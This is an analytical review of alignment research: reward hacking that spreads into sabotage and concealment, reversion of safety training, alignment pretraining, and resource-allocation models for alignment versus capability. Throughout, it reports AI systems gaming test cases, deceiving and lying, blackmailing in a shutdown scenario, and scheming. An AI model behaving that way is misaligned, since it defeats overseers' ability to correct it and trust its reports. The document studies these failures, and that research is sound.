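Tests of code can also fail, and those failures can affect more than coding. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks whose tests it could fool. The model learned to fool them and also began to misbehave in ways the tests had never rewarded, such as sabotaging work and hiding its intentions. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Similarly, the insecure code used by Betley and colleagues did little harm when they presented it as material for a security course.

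The study complicates the claim that skills get better feedback than values, because the model learned both skill and a willingness to fool people from the same signal, and that willingness can spread. The researchers chose tasks that were open to cheating and told the model about ways to cheat, so the study is evidence that this can happen, but much weaker evidence about how often it happens in normal training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also connects over-optimisation to emergent misalignment, arguing that strong optimisation pushes a model towards behaviour that its evaluator can't detect.

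### Unchecked skills and checkable values

Many skills have no quick test. A research programme or a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and luck affects the result. Until then, developers must rely on someone's opinion of the plan, and a model can learn to impress that person instead of planning well. The feedback explanation is therefore more convincing as a claim about what developers can check than about skills and values in general. If that claim is right, models should improve slowly at open-ended work and quickly acquire values that are visible in their answers.

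Del Pinal and colleagues' results fit this prediction. In their study, 500 safety examples were enough to make a model refuse many more harmful requests, and anyone who reads a refusal can recognise it. Overselling is harder to recognise because someone has to run the code. But the evidence on refusals and overselling comes from different models and kinds of training. A fair test would be to train one model on equal numbers of examples for each behaviour and compare the improvement.

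Developers can also make some values easier to check. For example, they could plant a known bug in a program and see whether the model reports it. Suppose overselling earns an extra 0.1 points when nobody checks and costs 1 point when a reviewer catches it. If reviewers check a fraction a of the reports, honesty scores better when

a × 1 > (1 − a) × 0.1

which means that they must check at least one report in eleven. A larger penalty would lower that number. But this only works if the model can't distinguish the checked cases from the rest. If it can, then being honest only when checked earns the most points of all.

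The other main reply is Millidge's argument that judging conduct is easier than producing it. Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit gives this some support, because it suggests that developers can get better judges by paying for larger models. METR's questions to o3 also suggest that a copy of the model could serve as a cheap judge, since it understands the work and can read every line of it. When o3 admitted that its plan went against the user's intention, its answers would have been accurate feedback, but when it judged its own gaming to be acceptable, a copy would probably have made the same mistake.

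## How late and sparse value training affects what lasts

Even accurate feedback on values might have little lasting effect if it comes late and in small amounts. According to the training-share explanation, values hold weakly because developers add them after pretraining, with far less data. If so, values would hold weakly even if they were simple, easy to check and had an attractor, and a taste for limericks added in the same way would hold just as weakly.

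Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then trains its values on 10 million, one millionth as many. At three quarters of a word per token and 100,000 words per novel, the pretraining data would fill 75 million novels and the value data would fill 75. This ratio overstates the value data's disadvantage, though, because most of the pretraining data has no bearing on how an AI assistant should behave.

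In the toy model of training, a goal stays where it is once supervision ends. The training-share explanation adds a spring of strength r that pulls the goal back towards g₀, where pretraining left it:

dg/dt = −2e(g − g*) − 2r(g − g₀)

With g₀ = 0, g* = 1, e = 1 and r = 0.1, value training brings the goal to 0.91. When that training stops, e falls to zero and the goal loses half of its remaining gain every 3.5 units of time. But gradient descent responds only to the data it is currently using, so pretraining text can't change a model after pretraining is over. The explanation therefore needs some other reason for r to be above zero.

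### The elasticity result

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed an explanation based on data compression. A model's loss on a token is roughly the number of bits it needs to encode that token, so training amounts to finding a short code for the training data. A model of limited size can't encode everything well, and it saves the most bits overall by encoding the largest dataset well.

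Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a much smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the model fits both of the others less well, and up to a constant factor

rate of decline on D₂ = (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of decline on D₁

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 million tokens of alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would decline about a million times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

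The main theoretical limitation they acknowledge is that they assume probability within each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. They say researchers still need to study its real form. A further problem is that the theorem treats the model as having learned all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence. If models weighted all their data by size, 10 million tokens would barely have changed their behaviour in the first place.

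The experiments don't depend on the theorem. To test for "resistance", the team fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each one at three points. They then trained earlier versions on the later versions' answers, and later versions on the earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers always gave a lower loss, but the gap ranged from 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229) to just 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). The two directions used different texts, so part of the gap may be because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

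To test for "rebound", Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained state. Training on positive and negative film reviews produced the same pattern.

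The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The theory predicts this pattern, which would be bad news for developers of much larger models. But larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so they may simply have picked up the unsafe behaviour faster.

### What later work found about reversion

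*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this result. It argues that the examples most likely to trigger reversion are those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

The most thorough follow-up confirms the rebound but changes the explanation. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide each change in a model's alignment into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current habits. In the simplest case,

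rebound = −P₊ · Σa² + P₋ · Σb²

P₊ is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned, and P₋ is the probability that it won't. Each a is the probability of a possible next word in aligned answers, and each b is the same for misaligned ones. The sum of squares is large if the model nearly always uses the same few words. Suppose P₊ is 0.9 and misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten words, so that Σb² = 0.1. If aligned answers always begin with one of two equally likely words, Σa² is 0.5 and the rebound is −0.44. If aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten words, the rebound is only −0.08.

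The formula does not include the pretraining data or the size of any dataset. Under it, a model that is nearly always misaligned also rebounds towards alignment. Huang and colleagues found reversals in both directions in models of up to eight billion parameters. Models they had made broadly misaligned recovered after a few steps of training on harmless data. This suggests that what a model learns late in training is easy to undo whether it is good or bad, so reversion gives no special reason for pessimism about good values.

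To test the claim about narrow habits, researchers taught models safety with four datasets, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Among models that were equally safe after this training, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. A developer may therefore be able to reduce r by making the value data more varied, without adding more of it.

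In another experiment, the team taught a model a behaviour, reversed it until the model scored about the same as it had at the start, and then taught the behaviour again. The longer the first round of training had lasted, the faster the model relearned. The first round had evidently left a trace that didn't show in the model's behaviour, which Huang and colleagues say a pull towards pretraining can't explain by itself. This is encouraging if the model was first taught honesty, but a model repaired after misalignment may also relapse quickly. The team couldn't measure the two forces directly in full-size models, so the experiments show only that behaviour changes in the way the theory predicts.

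### Teaching values during pretraining

If values are weak because they come late, developers could teach them earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

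On scenarios related to the documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%. On scenarios from textbooks, for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rates to 31% and 22% respectively. The advantage of the added documents lasted through fine-tuning on about four billion tokens and 270,000 preference pairs. When the fine-tuned models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with the added documents 9%.

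These results support the idea that the share of value data matters, but not that early is better than late. Another model saw its documents only in the last 1% of base training, for a total of 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion. Yet after fine-tuning it chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion after pretraining, notes that a model may remember what it learns last more strongly.

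In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same safety measures at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. The later starts often produced the most robust models under ordinary use, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning worked better when the researchers steered the model towards safe answers as it generated them.

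### OpenAI's negative result

Tice and colleagues used small models and fine-tuned them without reinforcement learning on reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI tried their documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

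On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On seven chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on good examples behaved better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. When the models acted as agents, including on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

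Reading about AI misconduct may make it easier for a model to learn to avoid misconduct later. In a similar result from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on bad examples behaved better after fine-tuning than the ordinary one. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail also improved during the reinforcement learning, which had nothing to do with values. Training skills therefore doesn't always cause the loss of alignment that *Selective Generalization* reported.

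Anthropic had more success with its own documents. In one experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained base models on material about its constitution for Claude models and stories about admirable AI characters. This reduced blackmail in a fictional shutdown scenario from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the advantage of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

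| Study | Documents | Later training | Effect of good documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems making high-stakes choices | Chat and preference training, some of it on safety | Large on two-option scenarios |
| OpenAI | A sample of the same documents | Reasoning, with no safety training | Small on two-option scenarios, none clear elsewhere |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories with reasons for good conduct | General chat, then harmlessness training | Large on blackmail and similar scenarios |

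The later training seems the most likely reason for the different results. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness, which reinforced what the documents taught, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers to unrelated problems. The documents also differed, since the constitution describes the character the model will later play and explains the reasons for its conduct. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few, that earlier training might last longer, and that the documents might make models better at recognising tests. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's good documents had a clear advantage over its bad ones.

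### Coverage and quantity

Kutasov and colleagues attribute blackmail by an earlier Claude model to its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chats without tools. When placed in an office with access to email, the model apparently treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in such stories do. In a related sabotage test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is a kind of reversion to pretraining, but it results from a gap in what the value training covered and can occur without any later training.

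*Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates such gaps with a network that learns to recognise forks. If it has trained on forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but falls between those examples. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below against the light, is much further from anything in the training set. The post treats the step from chatbot to running the world as this larger kind of gap.

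The number of training tokens is a poor guide to how firmly a value takes hold. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 30 million tokens in which an AI system resists temptations much like those in the tests, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, and misconduct fell to about 1%. To get that low with examples resembling the tests, they had needed about 85 million tokens and answers that explained their reasons.

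### When later training disagrees

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how much contrary data it takes to undo this kind of training. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

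A model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time when the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The paper gives the size of this contrary data as both 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, so the charter documents were more than 2,000 times as large on either count.

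This result is hard to explain with a theory in which the larger dataset wins. But the other 98% of the fine-tuning examples were neutral, so only the contrary 2% distinguished the two motives. About the same share of distinguishing examples had taught the CoinRun agent to seek the coin. Pretraining may also have some influence. In the opposite experiment, fine-tuning with 2% charter examples reduced how often the model chose the cheapest crew only from 92% to 46%, perhaps because models already associate business decisions with saving money.

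The type of later training also mattered. In a different model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Most of these results come from single training runs in an artificial setting, and the researchers expect AI companies to have better methods.

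A more capable model might resolve such a conflict by reasoning about it. *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes hypothetical developers who train a system to reason well and seek power ruthlessly, and only at the end train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. The post predicts that a strong reasoner would decide it had been mistaken about its goals. If so, late value training would be most fragile where it contradicts the rest of training, regardless of how much of the training it makes up.

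### Whether late skills fade too

If values fade because developers add them late and with little training, skills added the same way should fade as readily. Some evidence suggests that they do. Ji and colleagues found resistance in ordinary instruction-following, which is largely a skill, as well as in safety. Both they and Huang and colleagues also saw sentiment rebound in film reviews, where cheerfulness is a habit of style.

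The closest test of a technical skill is Baines and colleagues' work on "Python 4", a fictional programming language. Models read up to 200 million tokens about its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and were then fine-tuned on up to 1,024 examples that demonstrated four rules and left out four others. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size used the demonstrated rules more and the others less. The charter experiments showed a similar weakness. After fine-tuning on five of the charter's seven clauses, the largest model followed the other two only 53% of the time, though this was well above the 19% for a model that had never read the charter.

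The model that had switched to the cheapest crew still recited the charter, and still stated a preference for following rules, about as well as the model that had not switched. By the definitions used here, it kept its capability but lost its goal. However, the comparison favours the capability, because the contrary examples had rewarded a different choice of crew and nothing had rewarded forgetting the charter.

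The same imbalance exists in real development. Nobody trains a model on wrong proofs after teaching it to reason, and later work on code or science gives it more practice at reasoning. Training on coding tasks gives it little practice at honesty, and may reward overselling if the scoring has errors. Skills taught late may still get plenty of training. Kutasov and colleagues note that reinforcement learning for capabilities is growing and changing rapidly, and warn that standard safety data may not generalise as well as before. Reasoning might therefore outlast honesty even if both were equally easy to undo.

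None of these experiments measured whether reasoning taught by reinforcement learning fades. Researchers could test this by teaching one model a new kind of mathematics and the habit of reporting its own bugs, in equal amounts, then training some copies on unrelated text, some on wrong mathematics and some on reports that hide bugs. If the training-share explanation is right, the two lessons should fade at about the same rate when copies train on unrelated text, and at about the same rate when copies train on the opposite of each lesson. If the bug-reporting habit fades faster in both comparisons, something other than the timing and quantity of its training must make it weaker.

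## What each explanation implies for dividing resources

Rogero bases a prediction about dividing resources on the supposed difference between goodness and competence. If someone who wanted a really competent AI system put about half of their resources into making it smarter and half into making it nicer, he would expect much faster progress on "smart" than on "good". He expects the same from most other splits.

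Testing this would require a common unit for the two kinds of progress, such as the fraction of the distance covered to each target. Suppose "smart" takes 100 units of effort to reach and "good" takes 1,000. If a developer splits effort equally, it covers the distance to "smart" ten times as fast, and "smart" stays ahead until "good" gets about 91% of the effort. If "good" took only 150 units, "smart" would still be ahead whenever "good" got less than 60% of the effort. So on this measure, if Rogero is right about an equal split, he is also right about most other splits.

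But a prediction about rates of progress doesn't determine the best way to divide resources. One developer who accepted the prediction might give goodness 91% so that both targets are reached at the same time. Another might conclude that goodness is out of reach and that nobody should build the system. To set a budget, a developer needs to know how much alignment effort a system requires as it becomes more capable, and the four explanations imply different amounts.

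### A one-time cost

The following model is hypothetical, and nobody has measured its quantities. A developer has E units of effort a year, including staff, computation and data. The developer puts a share s into alignment and the rest into capability, and each additional unit achieves as much as the one before.

If complexity is the obstacle, the main job is to find a way of specifying good values and getting them into a system. Later systems can reuse the answer, so alignment is largely a fixed cost. If it costs F units and the developer has T years,

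s = F / (E × T)

With F = 100 and E = 10, a developer with 20 years needs a share of 50%, and one with 40 years needs 25%, so delay lowers the required share.

The deadline usually depends on capability work, however. Suppose systems become dangerous after K units of capability effort, and alignment has to be ready by then. The share becomes

s = F / (F + K)

The 20-year case corresponds to K = 100 and the 40-year case to K = 300. Total effort E no longer appears in the formula. If every budget fell by half, danger would arrive later, but alignment would be no closer to completion when it did. A delay helps only if alignment work continues while capability work slows.

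*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from the early days of ChatGPT, considers the same case. It argues that if a solution exists that works for systems of any capability, what matters is whether humanity could raise enough resources to find it before it is too late. Even a very inefficient search does little harm unless the resources needed are close to the most humanity could raise.

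F is an amount of effort, and the length of a description in bits is a poor guide to it. F may also fall over time. Suppose specifying human values would have taken 100 units of effort before language models existed and takes 10 now. A developer who spent 50 units early on used five times the effort the whole task now requires. This favors waiting until models supply more of the description, if waiting is safe. The argument doesn't apply to the choice between a pointer to goodness and a pointer to approval, because a better model represents both concepts better.

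### A recurring cost

If attraction is the obstacle, almost any useful training improves competence, while good goals need deliberate work. Suppose each unit of capability effort requires d units of alignment effort. Then

s = d / (1 + d)

This gives a share of 50% for d = 1 and 91% for d = 10. A share of 5% is enough only if d is at most 1/19. The share doesn't depend on the number of years, so delay doesn't lower it.

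If nothing pulls on a system's goal, a good goal stays in place, and developers have to instil it only once. They have to repeat the work if further capability training keeps disturbing the goal, or if they have to start again with each new model.

How fast drift recurs depends on whether the disturbances are related. Suppose each training task takes one unit of capability effort and pushes the goal by one unit, and correcting one unit of drift takes one unit of alignment effort. Independent pushes mostly cancel out, so alignment requires about 9% of total effort after 100 tasks and only 1% after 10,000. If every task pushes the goal the same way, alignment's share stays at 50%. Removing biases that many tasks have in common may therefore take less effort than correcting their effects one at a time.

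When alignment work starts again with each model, by contrast, its cost recurs but can become a smaller share of the total. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a rough guess that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built from. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model. If alignment costs 20 units per generation while the capability cost triples from 100 to 300 to 900, the alignment share of the total falls from 17% to 6% to 2%. But the post predicts that the same techniques will stop working at some point, particularly on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

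The post also describes a scenario in which AI systems do the alignment work for each new generation. If this work normally made up 1% of the new system's development cost, and using well-aligned systems made it 1,000% more expensive, it would still come to only 11%. The post adds the condition that the next generation must not carry a much higher penalty than the last. If each generation needed twice as much computation as the last to do the same work, the penalty would be eightfold after three generations.

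If corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, as Christiano proposes, developers would only have to get a system into the basin, so the effort required would again be fixed rather than recurring.

### When competence undoes earlier work

Soares expects growing competence to break earlier alignment. If so, the timing of alignment work matters more than its share of resources. For example, two developers might each spend 100 units on capability and 100 on alignment, but one finishes the alignment work before the system becomes generally competent and the other does it afterwards. If becoming generally competent destroys 90% of the system's existing alignment, the first developer keeps 10 units of alignment and the second keeps all 100.

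The second developer also has a highly competent system with no alignment until the work is finished. If such a system would resist correction, this order is the most dangerous one, even though it wastes the least effort.

A more detailed model gives a reason to spend early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Over 18 months, its systems go from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Gan takes a 75% probability of losing control of AI from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results depend on that assumption and are not forecasts.

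In this model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Raising safety's share of computing power to a constant 14.8%, by taking it from customer service, lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57.7%. For the same loss of service to customers, the company could start with more than a third of its computing power in safety and reduce that to 5% by the halfway point in capability. This lowers the probability to 51.0%, because early knowledge protects for longer and customers lose less while models are still weak.

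Gan also tests a version in which early knowledge loses half its value by the end. Without extra safety work, the probability of catastrophe rises to 87.4%, but the best constant share of resources stays the same. The test doesn't cover shares that change over time, or the much more complete and sudden loss that Soares fears.

Soares expects the system's trained habits to fail, but Gan's argument is about what researchers know. A discovery about how to give systems lasting motives could remain useful even if every trained habit disappeared. Early spending therefore seems best suited to research whose results would carry over to more competent systems, with some effort saved for retraining those systems.

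### Paying for better measurement

If poor feedback is the obstacle, only part of the alignment effort has the intended effect. Let u be the useful fraction. Useful alignment work is then u × s, and it has to equal d × (1 − s), which gives

s = d / (u + d)

| Alignment needed per unit of capability (d) | u = 1 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
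| 10 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

With d = 1, raising u from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the required share from 91% to 67%. A developer with 200 units in total can put only about 18 into capability at u = 0.1. At u = 0.5, a third of what remains after improving measurement can go to capability, so the developer could spend up to 145 units on that improvement and still have more for capability than before. The developer should therefore improve measurement first, if someone knows how to do so.

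When d = 10, the same improvement lowers the share only from 99% to 95%, but it raises the effort available for capability nearly fivefold, from about 1% to nearly 5%.

The fraction u describes wasted effort, such as ratings that contain random mistakes. If all raters share the same error, no value of s is high enough, because extra effort only brings the model closer to the wrong goal. In that case, alignment work needs better measurement to succeed, not just to take less effort.

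### Placing value data better

The training-share explanation is about the share of training data, which can be very different from the share of effort. Value data might make up a millionth of a model's training text and still take a large team to write. A developer could also move that text to an earlier stage of training at little cost. If values are weak because the model learns them late in training, this change would be a better use of money than a bigger alignment budget.

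Experiments only partly support moving value data earlier, since Tice et al. and Sam et al. both got good results when they started it late. Other changes seem more promising, such as using more varied value data and doing fresh value training after each round of skills training.

The content of the data may matter more than its timing or quantity. Kutasov and colleagues got the same result from advice on ethical dilemmas as from about 28 times as much data resembling their tests. That factor almost certainly doesn't apply to effort as a whole, because finding out which data worked also took effort. If it did, d = 10 would become d = 0.36 and the share would fall from 91% to 26%. Still, the result suggests that a budget can grow or shrink greatly without anyone changing their mind about how hard alignment is.

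### When capability work improves alignment

Some alignment may come free with capability. Better models understand instructions better, for example, and developers have commercial reasons to make them reliable. If each unit of capability work yields q units of alignment, dedicated effort has to supply only the difference:

s = (d − q) / (1 + d − q)

With d = 1, the share falls from 50% at q = 0 to 33% at q = 0.5 and 9% at q = 0.9. The share is zero once q reaches d. This is the simplest version of the optimists' case, and it doesn't require alignment to be easy. Even if d were 10, developers would need no separate alignment budget as long as q were also 10.

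*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. In the model's terms, this would mean that q is above zero but below d. The graphs illustrate intuitions and do not plot data, as the title indicates.

Reinforcement learning may have made q negative for a time. *Alignment is not solved*, a broadly optimistic post, lists worrying signs in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed its test cases, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and o3 lied often. If each unit of capability work sets alignment back by half a unit, so that q = −0.5, the required share at d = 1 rises to 60%. OpenAI's experiment with alignment documents is evidence against a negative q, since results on most of its chat tests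 improved during reinforcement learning on reasoning. q probably depends on which tasks developers use for training and how well they grade the model's work.

The value of d may also change. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current models as pretty well aligned but, as its title indicates, doesn't treat the problem as solved. A small share could be enough while d − q is 0.05 but fall far short if d rises to 1 in systems that people can't easily supervise.

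Measuring q is difficult because many safety tests also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares models' scores on safety benchmarks with a single measure of general capability, which accounts for about 70% of the variation in performance across ordinary benchmarks. When the two are highly correlated, a model can improve its safety score just by becoming more capable. A developer who used such a benchmark to estimate q would partly be counting capability as alignment. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a useless test could also have one.

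Alignment may also improve with time, independently of capability work. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns some things just by studying its deployed models. If the share is nine tenths instead, extra safety computing achieves little, while slowing capability research gives this learning longer to accumulate. In Gan's calculations, the company should then get additional safety by cutting capability research, however much customers could gain from faster progress. So the optimists' case supports a small alignment budget if alignment comes from capability work, but slower development if alignment mostly comes with time.

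### Work that serves both ends

Alignment work can improve capability too. Training on human ratings made models more helpful as well as better behaved, and a method that helps people supervise a system may also help them train a stronger one. Let p be the capability gained from each unit of alignment effort. With q = 0, the required share becomes

s = d / (1 + d − dp)

For d = 1 and p = 0.5, alignment's share is 67%, compared with 50% if alignment work had no side effects. The share reaches 100% at p = 1/d. Above that value, no division is enough, because each unit of alignment work creates more need for alignment than it meets. If d = 10, this happens once a unit of alignment work advances capability by more than a tenth of a unit.

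*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) makes a similar point without the arithmetic. A researcher can raise a model's safety score by improving its safety alone or by making it better at everything. The paper recommends that researchers show an improvement in the balance between safety and capability, and that the most cautious researchers avoid general capability gains altogether.

Gan reaches a less alarming result. When each unit of safety computing also contributes a fifth of a unit to capability research, the same constant shares leave the probability of catastrophe at 58.7% instead of 58.1%. But the company also finishes sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew about the side effect could direct more computing to safety work and lower the probability by another 5.4 percentage points. The results differ because Gan's company will reach a fixed level of capability regardless,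 and getting there sooner leaves more resources available. In the simpler model, more capability always creates more alignment work. The side effects of alignment research are therefore much more worrying for someone who hopes to stop at a safe level than for someone who thinks nobody will stop.

### Diminishing returns and separate faults

The formulas also assume that effort always pays at the same rate. Gan instead makes the rate of safety learning depend on the safety share as

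½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

At the starting share of 5%, the rate is 1. Doubling the share to 10% raises the rate by only about a fifth, and doubling the rate would take a share of 45%. Capability research also has diminishing returns. If the company halves its capability share, research runs at about 71% of its former pace, and completion takes 22.1 months instead of 18. When both kinds of research respond this weakly, large budget changes have smaller effects than the linear model implies. Gan chose these curves rather than estimating them, and the conclusions about who should pay are sensitive to some of them.

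Returns could also increase. If alignment needs one theoretical breakthrough, all the measurable progress might come from the last 10 of 100 units. A developer who judged the work by its early results would abandon it too soon.

Measuring alignment on a single scale can also obscure which traits a system lacks. In OpenAI's experiment, the models trained on good and bad examples each did better on a different test, so neither was simply more aligned. Suppose a safe system needs ten different traits, each requiring 10 units of resources. If a developer puts 20 units into each of the five most visible traits, all 100 units are used and the system still lacks the other five. Developers can therefore commit enough resources in total but divide them badly, especially if their company rewards whatever its tests can measure.

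### Whether partial alignment is worth anything

Even a correct estimate of the required share of resources doesn't tell a developer what to do if it has less than that. Rogero thinks partial progress has almost no value. He uses a stricter sense of alignment, in which a system is aligned only if its main motive is to work out people's values and act on them. In his view, any other system has goals that conflict with ours, and the outcome depends on whether it is capable enough to act on that conflict. He allows a possible exception for systems that are very nearly aligned, but doesn't think current methods can produce them.

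Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, takes almost the opposite view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying "risk is very elastic to how much people try". He has written that international coordination and substantial investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

Suppose alignment requires 100 units of resources and a developer has 40. On Rogero's view, using those 40 on alignment would barely reduce the danger, and the developer would do better to use them to delay capability until someone can supply the rest. On Greenblatt's view, using them on alignment could reduce the danger considerably. Gan's model assumes that each fixed addition to safety knowledge cuts the remaining danger by the same proportion, so partial work always helps. The fall from 75% to 57.7% relies on that assumption, so it can't persuade someone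 who rejects the assumption.

Partial alignment could also have an indirect benefit that the dispute leaves out. A coding model that reports nine tenths of its own bugs is not aligned in Rogero's sense, but its work is much easier to check, which raises u for whatever developers train next. That benefit depends on the unreported tenth being ordinary mistakes. If the model conceals the bugs that would lead its developers to retrain it, its honesty about the others gives them unwarranted confidence.

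## Proposed and actual divisions of resources

Greenblatt and Rogero have also argued over a specific budget. In an online discussion in 2025, Greenblatt imagined an AI company that devotes 5% of its resources to reducing the risk of an AI takeover. The 5% excludes safety work the company would do anyway for commercial reasons, such as fixing reward hacking that spoils its training runs. Apart from brief exceptions, the company never exceeds this share or slows down.

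### A company that spends 5%

Greenblatt asked two questions about "Deferable AI", his term for a system capable enough for people to hand all safety work over to it. He asked whether the company could align such a system by about the time it was built and, if so, whether the system could keep its successors safe while capability research continued with 95% of the resources.

For the first question, he supposed that the system arrives in late 2030. AI tools make safety research 2.5 times as fast in the second-last year and 4 times as fast in the last. With three ordinary years before that, researchers get about 9.5 years of work done in five. He put the chance that the system would be a schemer at 40% by default, falling to 25% if the company spends its 5% the way he expects companies to. He also saw a 60% chance that a system that wasn't scheming would still be unfit for the job, for example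 because of poor judgement on questions whose answers are hard to check. The chance of failure is then

1 − 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.70

For an ideal use of the same 5%, he gave figures of about 15% and 20% and put the overall risk at roughly 25%, although those two figures combine to 32%. He later called the 60% too pessimistic. The numbers are guesses, but if they are right, a company could more than halve the risk without using more resources.

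His rule of thumb for the second question was that things go well if more than 100,000 copies of the system get 20 years of work done before capability research produces much stronger systems. At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes six months, and he gave a 65% chance that the stronger systems would arrive sooner. But the systems doing the safety work would also improve during that time. He estimated that about 0.05 years would be enough if the next two improved systems were equivalent to versions running 3 and 10 times as fast. A simple average of the three speeds gives about 0.11 years, or 39 days, which is still well under six months. He put the chance of success at this stage at perhaps 80%.

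A commenter pointed out that Greenblatt had earlier mentioned a million AI systems working for 100 years each, which is 50 times as much labour. Greenblatt replied that differences of this size were within his margin of error, so the estimate is more useful for identifying what matters than for measuring it. Greenblatt describes the key quantity as the labour needed for alignment to keep up with a given step in capability, relative to the labour needed for the step itself. This is the ratio d in the allocation model.

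Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes what the second question requires. A system is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it would make its successors more aligned, wiser and better at managing the situation than it is. This goes beyond Christiano's basin for corrigibility, because an obedient but foolish system could still make a catastrophic choice. The direction of change matters as well as the starting point, because small losses compound. If each generation kept 95% of the last one's good judgement, about 60% would be left after ten generations.

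### Rogero's answer

Rogero replied on 9 October 2025 in *Alignment progress doesn't compensate for higher capabilities*. He accepts 5% for alignment as a fairly accurate picture of current priorities, and thinks it leads to disaster if alignment is at least as hard as capability and companies spend most of their resources on capability. Under those conditions, he argues, a company that puts 95% of its effort into capability will solve it first and have a very capable system with the wrong goals. He could understand someone proposing the reverse split, with 95% for alignment, once AI systems can do the research.

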